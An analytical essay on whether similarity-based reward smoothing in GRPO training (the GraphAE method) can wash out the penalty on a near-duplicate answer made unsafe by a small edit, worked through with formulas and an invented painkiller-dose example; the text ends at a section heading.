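# Can similarity-based credit assignment erase small edits that make an answer unsafe?

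## Similar answers, shared rewards and the small edit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making it more likely to repeat those that score well. For a language model, an attempt is a written answer to a prompt. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which gives it fluency and knowledge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that it also learns a tendency to reproduce the harmful or biased speech in those documents. Reinforcement learning then steers the model towards answers that people want.

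Normally each answer's score counts for that answer alone. Here, "similarity-based credit assignment" means letting similar answers share their scores, as some recent methods do. What the model learns from one answer then depends partly on how similar answers scored. Sharing is a sensible response to unreliable scores, but the worry is that two answers can be worded almost identically even when one of them would seriously harm a reader who followed it.

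### From scores to advantages

For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution and award 1 or 0. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so developers use a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a given prompt. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model on these rankings. They then use its scores to train the language model.

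A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 usually links rankings to scores. If two answers have the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has about a 95 per cent chance. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 2.1 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

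Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), builds on such comparisons. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra model, about as large as the language model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the average of a group instead. It works like this:

1. The language model writes G different answers to one prompt. These are the group. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question.
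2. The reward model, or a checking program, gives each answer a reward r.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage, a number for how much better or worse than its group the answer scored.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of answers with negative ones. Two brakes keep the model from moving too far: a cap on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

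The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Standardisation subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. For example, if three of four answers to a maths problem are right and the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. A single bad answer among good ones therefore gets a large penalty, which is desirable if it contains a dangerous mistake.

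Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derived several consequences of this set-up in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so one answer can only gain if others lose. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. When an answer fails because of one wrong digit, training applies the same penalty to the digit and the correct sentences around it.

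Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes two of GRPO's many variants. Dr. GRPO removes a bias that inflates the length of answers, and GSPO corrects for changes in the model over whole answers instead of single tokens. Both still compare an answer with its group. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) changes the formula itself. It still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so can magnify small differences in reward.

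Credit assignment is the problem of deciding what deserves the praise or blame for a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem and frames it as identifying which token, reasoning step or tool call within an attempt caused the outcome. The similarity-based methods considered here instead treat each answer as a whole and determine how much the scores of other answers should count towards its score.

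### Why anyone shares rewards

The main reason is that a single score from a reward model is a poor measurement. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same data, about 50,000 preference pairs, and had them score the same answers. The scores varied widely even for a plain statement of who created Superman. Over four sets of test questions, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, which is a typical spread of about two points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point lead raises the probability that an answer is preferred from 50 to 88 per cent.

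Some of that spread could be harmless. If one reward model scored every answer two points higher than another, GRPO would remove the difference when it subtracted the group's mean. So the three researchers also measured the gap between the better and the worse answer in each pair, and it varied substantially from model to model. Their ten models differed only in the final layer, which produces the score, so ten separate models might well disagree more.

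Noise like this affects safety. *CleanRM* (2026) compared ways of correcting unreliable human labels before a reward model learns from them, then trained language models on the resulting rewards with GRPO. Every correction method produced a safer model than the uncorrected labels did. For Qwen3-8B, the SelectiveRM method raised the safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 0.665 to 0.727. These methods correct the labels and don't average anything over neighbouring answers, but the results suggest that cleaner rewards can improve safety.

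The usual way to reduce noise in a measurement is to repeat it, but repeating human preference labels costs money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one label costs about 1.30 US dollars, compared with one or two cents for an example that language models write and judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a widely used family of reward models, gives a lower range of 10 to 70 cents per human-labelled pair. Human labels are also noisy, and *Human or Synthetic?* cites 63 per cent agreement between annotators on a well-known helpfulness dataset, where random labelling would give 50.

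Labels from specialists cost more. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical answers, paid licensed physicians 4 dollars per case and had a third, senior physician settle disagreements. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call expert labelling in medicine and finance "prohibitively expensive". They used a few labelled answers to help judge many unlabelled ones, by checking whether the model's internal representation of a new answer pointed the same way as those of known right or wrong answers. With labels for only a tenth of the data, their method outperformed training on the fully labelled set.

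A neighbour's reward, by contrast, needs no extra computation, since training has already produced it. If eight answers to a prompt are much alike and one scores far below the rest, its reward may be wrong. Li, Fu and Guo (2026) use this reasoning to justify their method, GraphAE, in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*. They argue that answers of similar quality can get noticeably different scores, so the rewards of similar answers should be moved closer together.

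### Measuring likeness

Sharing rewards between similar answers requires a number for how alike two answers are, which can be computed from their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands, that represents a text. It may come from a model built to produce embeddings or from the internal state of a language model or reward model as it reads the text. Each embedding is a point in a high-dimensional space, so one can measure how alike two texts are by the distance or angle between their embeddings.

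Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers by the angle between them. To calculate it, we multiply the lists entry by entry, add the products, and divide the sum by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI embedding model and reports a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of a high similarity score comes from two texts responding to the same request. The paper it criticises, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), found that a single model's answers to an open-ended prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, and took this as a sign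 that models repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much repetition of ideas can be inferred from such numbers. That dispute matters less for reward sharing than the high similarities themselves, because a GRPO group consists entirely of one model's answers to one prompt, which start out close together.

The similarities between pairs of answers define a graph, in which each answer is a point and a line connects every pair. A group of eight answers has 28 lines. Each line has an edge weight, a number for how strongly the two answers influence each other's reward, which is higher the more alike they are. Smoothing then replaces each answer's reward with a compromise between its own reward and those of its neighbours, with more similar neighbours counting for more.

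### One wrong dose

An invented example shows where this could go wrong. Someone asks a model how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take. The model writes a group of answers, and several are almost identical, with the same friendly opening and the same advice to read the leaflet and ask a pharmacist if in doubt. One of these near-copies has an extra zero, which makes the dose ten times too high.

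That extra zero is a small edit, a change of a word, number or negation that leaves most of an answer intact but makes it unsafe or false. The overdose answer forms a near-duplicate pair with each of its safe twins. Suppose the reward model detects the mistake and scores the overdose answer well below the others. Plain GRPO then gives that answer a large negative advantage, like the lone wrong answer to the maths problem. Smoothing raises its reward towards those of the safe twins and lowers theirs a little.

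Reward sharing assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, so it treats a large gap between close neighbours as a scoring error. This is often right, since two essays with the same theme and structure probably do deserve about the same reward. The assumption fails in the dose example because the gap reflects a real difference between the answers, despite their similar wording. Smoothing cannot distinguish these cases using only the rewards and edge weights.

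### What "erase" could mean

The question of whether smoothing erases the small edit combines at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

In the mildest sense, erasing the edit means shrinking the reward gap between the two near-duplicate answers. Some shrinking is almost inevitable, because the method is designed to bring the rewards of similar answers closer together.

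A smaller gap between rewards doesn't necessarily weaken the penalty, because the rewards are standardised afterwards. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, smoothing that raised the last reward to 0.9 would shrink the gap by nine tenths. The standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so the advantages would stay the same, at about +0.58 and −1.73. In the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the penalty would also shrink by nine tenths.

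Whether the unsafe answer stops being penalised relative to its group, meaning that its advantage rises to zero or above, depends on the other answers. Suppose the group also contains a few rambling, unhelpful replies with low rewards and no similar answers to raise them. The overdose answer, raised by the safe answers it closely resembles, could then end up above the group's average, and training would make it more likely.

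The third sense is whether the finished model gives the unsafe version more often. To test this, one would train two models in the same way, one with reward sharing and one without, ask both the same questions many times, and count the answers that give an overdose. No published experiment appears to have done this. One also can't infer the result from a single advantage, because a model trains on thousands of prompts and the push on a wrong digit also applies to every other word in the answer.

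Comparing the two models also helps separate the effect of smoothing from errors in the reward model. If the reward model failed to detect the extra zero, it gave the safe and unsafe answers the same reward, and smoothing had no penalty to erase. Both models might then give the wrong dose equally often, and the fault would lie with the reward model.

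## Averaging rewards over a graph of answers

GraphAE, which Li, Fu and Guo published in June 2026, adds one step to GRPO: it smooths the rewards before they become advantages.

Li and colleagues report that, besides scoring similar answers unevenly, reward models can give nearly the same score to answers that clearly differ in meaning, even when the model's internal state separates them. Smoothing can help with this too, because two answers with equal scores will get different ones if one has high-scoring neighbours and the other has low-scoring ones. But smoothing can't widen the gap between two answers with the same internal state, because they have the same neighbours. If the reward model represents a near-duplicate pair almost identically, smoothing can only shrink the gap between their rewards.

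### Building the graph

A reward model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, at each token of an answer. Its last layer turns the final token's hidden state into the score. GraphAE also uses that hidden state, 4,096 numbers in these experiments, as the answer's embedding z. This takes little extra compute because the reward model has already produced the hidden state.

The edge weight between answers i and j is

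Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

where ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings and σ is the bandwidth. This is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at distance zero and fades towards 0. GraphAE sets σ separately for each group, as the median of the non-zero distances between its answers. Two answers at the median distance then have a weight of 0.61. At half that distance the weight is 0.88, and at twice the distance it is 0.14. At a tenth of the median distance, where one might expect a near-duplicate pair, it is 0.995.

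The median distance is a common default for the bandwidth. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, explain why a middle value makes sense. A tiny bandwidth isolates every item, and a huge one gives every pair a weight of 1, so in both cases the distances no longer matter. They also note that the rule's origin is unclear and that it has little theory behind it.

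Because of the median, the weights depend on how close answers are relative to the rest of the group, so doubling every distance would leave them unchanged. Half the pairs have a weight of at least 0.61, however different the answers are. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) points out that a graph connecting every pair is useful only if the similarity formula picks out local neighbourhoods. GraphAE's formula does this rather loosely, because an answer at a middling distance still has considerable influence.

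### Solving for the new rewards

Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the original rewards and x₁, x₂ and so on the new ones. GraphAE chooses the new rewards that minimise

Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ Σ Kᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the second sum counts each pair once. The first part grows as the new rewards move away from the old ones. The second grows when similar answers have different rewards, and the smoothing strength λ determines how much that matters. At λ = 0 the rewards stay as they were.

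To find the minimum, we take the derivative with respect to each xᵢ, set it to zero and divide by two:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) + λ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) = 0

Solving this for xᵢ gives

xᵢ = (rᵢ + λ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ xⱼ) / (1 + λ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ)

with both sums running over the other answers. So each new reward is a weighted average, in which the answer's own score has weight 1 and each neighbour's new reward has weight λKᵢⱼ. In a group of eight, 14 of the 28 pairs have weights of at least 0.61, so the neighbours' weights add up to at least 2.1 per answer on average. When λ is 1, a typical answer's own score therefore has less direct say than its neighbours do together.

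Each new reward depends on the others, so all the equations have to be solved together, which is easiest with matrices. Let K be the table of edge weights, and let D be a table that has the row sums of K on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is

L = D − K

Multiplying L by the list of new rewards x gives, for each answer i, exactly the sum Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) from the derivative. The whole set of equations becomes x − r + λLx = 0, or (I + λL)x = r, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Hence

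x = (I + λL)⁻¹ r

Von Luxburg shows that xᵀLx equals the sum of Kᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs. This sum can't be negative, so I + λL has an inverse and a unique solution always exists. The calculation takes 0.8 milliseconds for a group of eight.

Li and colleagues first write the GraphAE objective with a sum over all i and j, which counts every pair twice, but their solution matches the version that counts each pair once. This matters for reimplementation because the same λ puts twice as much weight on smoothing in their first formula as in their solution.

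Each column of L sums to zero, so the new rewards have the same total as the old ones. GraphAE only moves reward around within the group, so if a bad answer gains reward, the other answers together lose the same amount.

### A borrowed denoising formula

Engineers have long used this formula to clean up noisy measurements. *Graph Signal Denoising Using Regularization by Denoising and Its Parameter Estimation* (2025) gives the same solution and describes the method as well known. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012) explains that the method assumes the true values vary smoothly over the graph and the measurements add random noise to them.

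The 2012 article demonstrates the formula on a grainy photograph. Each pixel is a point on the graph, connected to the pixels around it, and the weight of each connection depends on how similar the two pixels are in brightness. The formula smooths the flat areas but blurs outlines less than an ordinary filter does, because pixels on opposite sides of an outline differ in brightness and so are weakly connected.

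GraphAE lacks this protection. It computes its weights from the hidden states alone, so a sharp drop in reward between two close answers doesn't weaken their connection, and averaging blurs the drop. This could happen to the reward gap between a safe answer and its unsafe near-duplicate if their hidden states barely differ.

### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and each model wrote eight answers per prompt. A reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family supplied the scores and hidden states. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 for Qwen and 0.5 for Llama.

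They tested the trained models on three benchmarks of open-ended questions, all of which use another language model as the judge. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 report how often the judge prefers the model's answer to one from an older version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled rate, which corrects for judges' liking for long answers. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10. The results for Qwen were:

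| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.7 | 33.41 | 33.74 | 7.59 |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 35.94 | 36.26 | 7.84 |
| GRPO with GraphAE | 57.8 | 44.21 | 42.85 | 7.85 |

The largest gains in the study are 6.3 points on Arena-Hard and 8.27 on AlpacaEval (6.59 after correcting for length). The Arena-Hard scores have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about two points either way, which covers uncertainty in the evaluation but not variation between training runs.

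Llama improved less, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 35.53 to 36.03 per cent, although its length-controlled win rate rose from 34.85 to 37.56 per cent. GraphAE also helped when Li and colleagues combined it with GSPO and with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Adding GraphAE raised Qwen's Arena-Hard score by 4.0 points with GSPO and 4.4 with RLOO.

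Qwen also trained faster with GraphAE, matching plain GRPO's best Arena-Hard score after 30,000 steps instead of 50,000. With Eurus-RM-7B, a different reward model whose hidden states tracked reward differences less closely, the Arena-Hard gain under GRPO fell to 2.9 points.

Arena-Hard scores changed little over a broad range of λ values, so they are of little use in choosing λ for safety. A larger λ shrinks the reward gap between near-duplicates further, but the overall score could stay about the same.

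### Where the gain comes from

Li and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, to find out which part of the method mattered. The simplest replaced the graph with uniform smoothing, which moves every reward the same fraction α of the way towards the group's mean. This brought little or no improvement, and heavy smoothing made the results worse. At α = 0.7, Qwen's length-controlled AlpacaEval rate was 34.51 per cent, compared with 36.26 per cent for plain GRPO.

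This comparison is odd because standardisation should cancel uniform smoothing almost entirely, as in the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The paper gives two formulas for GRPO, one that divides by the standard deviation and one that doesn't. If the experiments used the formula without the division, uniform smoothing weakened the training signal, which could explain the drop. Otherwise, the drop is probably chance variation between training runs. Even then, GraphAE's gain of 6.59 points is much larger than the drop.

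The other ablations kept the graph but changed how it measured similarity. One based the edge weights on the rewards themselves, so that answers with close scores counted as similar. This is the closest equivalent of the photograph example, and it would mostly preserve a large penalty, since a big gap in reward means a weak connection. But the results were about the same as for plain GRPO, so nearly all the benefit was lost.

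Using hidden states from the model being trained, instead of from the reward model, gave a moderate improvement. General similarity of content therefore seems to help somewhat, and the reward model's representations of the answers help more.

In the last ablation, Li and colleagues shuffled the hidden states, so that each answer got the neighbours of some other answer in its group. The trained model did worse than with plain GRPO on every measure. So sharing rewards between mismatched answers does damage, at least when the whole graph is wrong. An unsafe near-duplicate is a milder case, with a few misleading connections in a graph that may otherwise be sensible, and the shuffling experiment doesn't measure how much harm those would do.

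### How much the rewards changed

Li and colleagues also compared the rewards before and after smoothing in 120 groups. Smoothing substantially reduced the spread within groups and the differences between neighbours. The formula guarantees both reductions, so we can't tell from them whether the lost differences were noise.

The change in the answers' ranking is more informative. On average, smoothing reversed the order of 6.25 per cent of pairs, which is fewer than two of the 28 pairs in each group of eight answers, or about 210 pairs in all. The cosine similarity between the old and new rewards was 0.905, so the overall pattern stayed similar. Li and colleagues conclude that GraphAE removes noise without destroying the structure of the preferences.

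That may be true on average, but the paper doesn't report which pairs changed order. The 6.25 per cent rate could come almost entirely from pairs whose original scores were nearly equal, which would hardly matter, or it could include cases where an answer with a serious mistake overtook a dull but harmless one, which would matter a lot. Unsafe near-duplicates are probably rare among answers to ordinary prompts, so the average would barely change even if smoothing handled all of them badly.

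The reversal rate is also a poor test for the near-duplicate pair. Two answers with identical hidden states always keep their order, because smoothing pulls both towards the same neighbours and only narrows the gap between them. An overdose answer could lose most of its penalty and still rank just below the safe answer, which would not count as a reversal. The cosine can miss this loss too, because it compares the pattern of the rewards and not the size of the gaps.

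Li and colleagues also sorted groups by the standard deviation of their rewards under plain GRPO, then measured how the average reward for the same prompts changed with GraphAE. Where the standard deviation was below 2.5, the average reward fell by 1.4 points, and 38.1 per cent of groups improved. Between 2.5 and 5 it fell by 1.0, and between 5 and 7.5 it rose by 0.6. Above 7.5 it rose by 10.4 points, and 70.8 per cent of groups improved. Li and colleagues take this to mean that GraphAE is most useful where rewards are noisy.

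Some of this could be a selection effect. A group often has a wide spread because one or two answers scored very low, which also lowers its average. A fresh set of answers to the same prompt would then tend to score better under either method. A wide spread can also come from a reward model correctly giving a dangerous answer a very low score, rather than from noise.

### The missing safety test

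Li and colleagues began every training prompt with an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", but they ran no safety benchmark. As of early December 2026, no one else appears to have published a replication or a safety test of GraphAE.

Their benchmark gains can't fill this gap. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that the preferences of judges of this kind did not correlate with concrete measures of safety. In an experiment with edits similar to those at issue here, they changed one important fact in each of a model's answers to the Arena-Hard questions, for example from "always true" to "never true". The model's score dropped by only 13 per cent, compared with 96 per cent when the answers were rewritten in a sarcastic tone with the facts intact. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the newer GPT-4.1, which judged GraphAE on Arena-Hard, may penalise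 factual errors more. Still, a model could plausibly gain several points on such a benchmark while making more mistakes of this kind.

More helpful models aren't reliably safer, either. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many ways of training tool-using models and found that safety fell as helpfulness rose (R² = 0.77). Those experiments didn't involve reward sharing, so they don't show that GraphAE makes models less safe, but they are a good reason to measure its effect on safety.

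Similar papers have measured safety. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) reports results on the same family of benchmarks, along with the share of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard classified as harmless, which was 91.29 per cent for one of its models. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares its models on a dataset of human preferences about harmlessness. *CleanRM* is the closest precedent because it used GRPO and changed only the reward model. It used three safety tests, HarmBench, FFT and DAN, and SelectiveRM raised Qwen3-8B's FFT score from 0.287 to 0.432.

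Running GraphAE through the same tests would be a useful start, but a benchmark like HarmBench mainly measures whether a model helps people who ask for something dangerous. The person asking about painkillers has made a reasonable request, and the danger is one wrong digit in an otherwise good answer. A test for such errors would need ordinary questions and a careful check of the details in each answer.

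## How much of a penalty survives the averaging

The numbers below come from applying GraphAE's smoothing formula to the painkiller example with invented rewards, except where a sentence credits a study. The safe answers get a reward of 1, the answer with the extra zero gets 0, and a rambling but harmless reply gets 0.2. Each group has eight answers, and λ is 1 unless stated otherwise, as in GraphAE's runs with Qwen.

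### The gap inside a near-duplicate pair

Call the two answers 1 and 2, and let w be the edge weight between them. Their embeddings almost coincide, so they lie about equally far from any third answer. To keep things simple, suppose both have the same weight c to each of the other G − 2 answers. The smoothing equation for answer 1 is then

(x₁ − r₁) + λw(x₁ − x₂) + λc Σₖ (x₁ − xₖ) = 0

where k runs over the other answers. Answer 2 has the same equation with 1 and 2 swapped. If we subtract one equation from the other, every xₖ cancels, which leaves

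x₁ − x₂ = (r₁ − r₂) / (1 + λ((G − 2)c + 2w))

Under this gap rule, smoothing shrinks the gap but can't reverse it, because the divisor is never below 1. For a near-duplicate pair, w is close to 1. With λ = 1, the divisor is 3 if the pair has no other neighbours and 9 if all eight answers are near-duplicates, so between a third and a ninth of the gap survives. With λ = 0.5, between a half and a fifth survives.

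The rule also holds if c differs from one outsider to the next, as long as both members of the pair have the same weight to each. The sum of those weights then replaces (G − 2)c. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *The Matrix-Forest Theorem and Measuring Relations in Small Social Groups*, studied the same inverse matrix as a measure of how closely people in a group are connected. They call a set of points with identical outside links a macrovertex, and they proved that changing the links inside it has no effect on the points outside. So for the near-duplicate pair, w only affects how reward is split between the two answers.

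The GraphAE paper contains a pair of this kind. A prompt asked for a table of running totals from 1 to 5. One answer had 15 in every row, while its nearest neighbour had the correct 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. The edge weight between them was 0.903. The reward model scored the wrong table higher, at 1.400 against 1.322, and smoothing lowered the wrong table's score to 1.361. Li and colleagues present this as a successful correction, but they give no smoothed reward for the correct table. If the two tables had roughly the same links to the rest of their group, the gap rule implies that the wrong one still ranked first.

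### When standardisation restores the penalty

Standardisation cancels smoothing whenever smoothing turns every reward r into ar + b, with a positive, as it did in the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean becomes a times the old mean plus b, and the standard deviation becomes a times the old one. Subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a, so the advantages stay the same. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which deals with training on several rewards at once, gives this proof.

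Smoothing has this form when every edge weight w in a group equals the same constant c. The gap rule then divides every gap by 1 + λGc, and the mean does not change. Standardisation restores the original advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the code adds to avoid dividing by zero. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same standardisation, so the cancellation applies to GSPO too.

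*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in the smallest case, a group of two, standardising the rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1 however close their rewards are, so smoothing a group of two changes nothing.

In a group of seven safe answers and one overdose answer, all equally far apart, the median bandwidth gives every weight a value of 0.607. Smoothing then shrinks the gap between safe and unsafe from 1 to 0.17, but the overdose answer's advantage is −2.65 both before and after smoothing. That is the largest penalty possible in a group of eight. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proved that no standardised advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1) in size.

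Real distances are never all equal, so the cancellation is only approximate. But as long as the other seven rewards are equal, the overdose answer keeps a negative advantage whatever the weights. Smoothing can lower an answer's reward only if some neighbour's smoothed reward is lower still. So if a safe answer ended up lowest, its new reward would be at least 1, and so would every other answer's. That is impossible, because the group's average is below 1 and smoothing doesn't change it. For the penalty to vanish, another answer in the group must also score worse than the safe ones.

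In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often a model's answers to a question all resemble one another, sampling ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten fell into one cluster on 40 per cent of the questions when Liu grouped them by shared word pairs, and on 79 per cent when Liu grouped them by embedding similarity. The rate depends heavily on the model. In smaller comparisons by word pairs, it was 28.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B, 5.5 per cent for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.5 per cent for a model trained with the Tulu-3 recipe. Liu didn't count groups in which most answers agree and a few don't, which are the ones where smoothing can do harm.

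### Six near-duplicates and two weak answers

Suppose two of the seven safe answers are replaced with weak, rambling replies, so the group has five safe answers, the overdose answer and two weak replies with a reward of 0.2. Suppose also that the six near-duplicates are equally far from one another and the weak replies are several times further away.

Of the 28 pairs, 15 are between two of the six near-duplicates, so the median distance, which sets the bandwidth, is the distance between two near-duplicates. The weight between any two of them is 0.607, and the weights between them and the weak replies are almost 0. The weak replies' weight to each other makes no difference because they have the same reward.

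The divisor in the gap rule is 1 + 6 × 0.607, or about 4.64, so the gap between the overdose answer and each safe one falls from 1 to 0.22. The overdose answer's reward rises from 0 to 0.65, and the safe answers' rewards fall from 1 to 0.87. Chebotarev and Shamis also proved that each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, in which an item's own value has the most weight. In the overdose answer's new reward, its own score has a weight of 35 per cent and each of the five safe answers' scores has a weight of 13 per cent. The weak replies stay at 0.2.

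Smoothing leaves the mean at 0.675 but moves the overdose answer from far below it to only 0.02 below. After standardisation, the answer's advantage goes from −1.59 to −0.08, so the penalty almost disappears. With λ = 0.5, the value used for Llama, the advantage would be −0.46.

The weak replies' advantage meanwhile falls from −1.12 to −1.68, although their rewards haven't changed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed the same kind of effect in *SetGRPO* when they had a grader score the same groups of answers twice. A change in one answer's score shifted the advantages of the whole group, because all the answers share one mean and one standard deviation.

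The squares of the eight advantages always add up to 8. The overdose answer accounted for 32 per cent of that total before smoothing and less than 0.1 per cent afterwards, while the two weak replies' share rose from 31 to 70 per cent. The model still gets a strong signal from this prompt, but nearly all the penalty now applies to rambling instead of the overdose.

A slightly larger λ turns the remaining penalty into a reward, because the overdose answer's advantage reaches zero at a λ of about 1.17. The version of the GraphAE objective that counts each pair twice would give the overdose answer an advantage of +0.21 at λ = 1, so training would make that answer more likely.

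### Four near-duplicates and four weak answers

A group with more weak answers is less dangerous, at least with the median bandwidth. In a group of three safe answers, the overdose answer and four weak replies that resemble one another, only 12 of the 28 pairs lie within a cluster, and 16 connect the two clusters. The median distance is therefore the distance between clusters, so pairs that connect them get a weight of 0.607. The near-duplicates are much closer together, so their weights to one another are about 1.

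By the gap rule, smoothing now shrinks the gap between the overdose answer and a safe one by a factor of 7.4, from 1 to 0.13. The gap shrinks more than in the previous group, yet much more of the penalty survives, with the overdose answer's advantage going from −1.15 to −0.86. This is because the clusters are now connected too, so smoothing also pulls the safe answers down towards the weak ones, shrinking that gap by nearly as large a factor, and standardisation then stretches all the gaps again.

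No value of λ would reverse the penalty in this group. As λ grows without limit, the overdose answer's advantage rises only to −0.81.

Narrowing the bandwidth to 0.47 times the median distance lowers the weight between clusters in the same group from 0.607 to 0.1. The near-duplicates still have weights of about 1 to one another, but the weak answers barely affect them. The overdose answer's advantage becomes +0.09.

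The table gives the calculated advantages for all three cases with λ = 1.

| Group and bandwidth | Overdose answer | Each safe answer | Each weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six near-duplicates, two weak; median | −1.59 → −0.08 | +0.77 → +0.69 | −1.12 → −1.68 |
| Four near-duplicates, four weak; median | −1.15 → −0.86 | +1.28 → +1.29 | −0.67 → −0.75 |
| Four near-duplicates, four weak; narrower | −1.15 → +0.09 | +1.28 → +1.22 | −0.67 → −0.94 |

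### Why the make-up of the group decides

The overdose answer's distance from the group's mean has two parts. Its cluster is better than average, which lifts it. Within that cluster it is worse than average, which drops it. Smoothing shrinks both parts, but usually not equally. With n near-duplicates, weight w within the cluster and weight c between clusters, it divides the drop by

1 + λ(nw + (G − n)c)

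and the lift by

1 + λGc

If w and c are equal, these divisors are the same and standardisation undoes the smoothing. The more w exceeds c, the faster the drop shrinks relative to the lift. Once the lift is larger than the drop, the unsafe answer has a positive advantage. The calculated values in units of reward are:

| Group and bandwidth | Lift | Drop | Difference after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
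| Six near-duplicates, two weak; median | 0.158 → 0.158 | 0.833 → 0.180 | −0.021 |
| Four near-duplicates, four weak; median | 0.275 → 0.047 | 0.750 → 0.101 | −0.054 |
| Four near-duplicates, four weak; narrower | 0.275 → 0.153 | 0.750 → 0.139 | +0.014 |

A bandwidth that separates clusters cleanly is harmful here, although it is normally useful in a similarity graph. It keeps a good cluster's score high while averaging away the penalty on its one unsafe answer. A wide bandwidth averages all the answers together, but standardisation can largely correct for that.

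With the median rule, the group's split determines which of these outcomes occurs. Garreau and colleagues analysed the rule for data in two clusters. In a large sample, at least half of all pairs lie within a cluster, so the median reflects the distances inside clusters. This can fail in a group of eight. With a split of six and two, 16 of the 28 pairs lie within a cluster, but with five and three only 13 do, so the median reflects the distances between clusters instead.

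One answer can therefore change the result a lot. If one of the five safe answers in the first case were a weak reply instead, the median would jump to the distance between clusters. The overdose answer's advantage would go from −1.34 to −1.00, and three quarters of the penalty would remain. Real distances vary more than these, so the change would be less abrupt, but the example shows how little control a user has over the outcome for a given prompt.

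How much of the penalty survives also depends on the reward model's score. In the group with six near-duplicates, if the overdose answer scores −2 instead of 0, smoothing changes its advantage from −2.48 to −1.89, so most of the penalty survives. If it scores 0.5, smoothing changes its advantage from −0.68 to +0.29. Smoothing is therefore most dangerous when the reward model gives an unsafe edit only a small penalty.

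### Comparison with GraphAE's own figures

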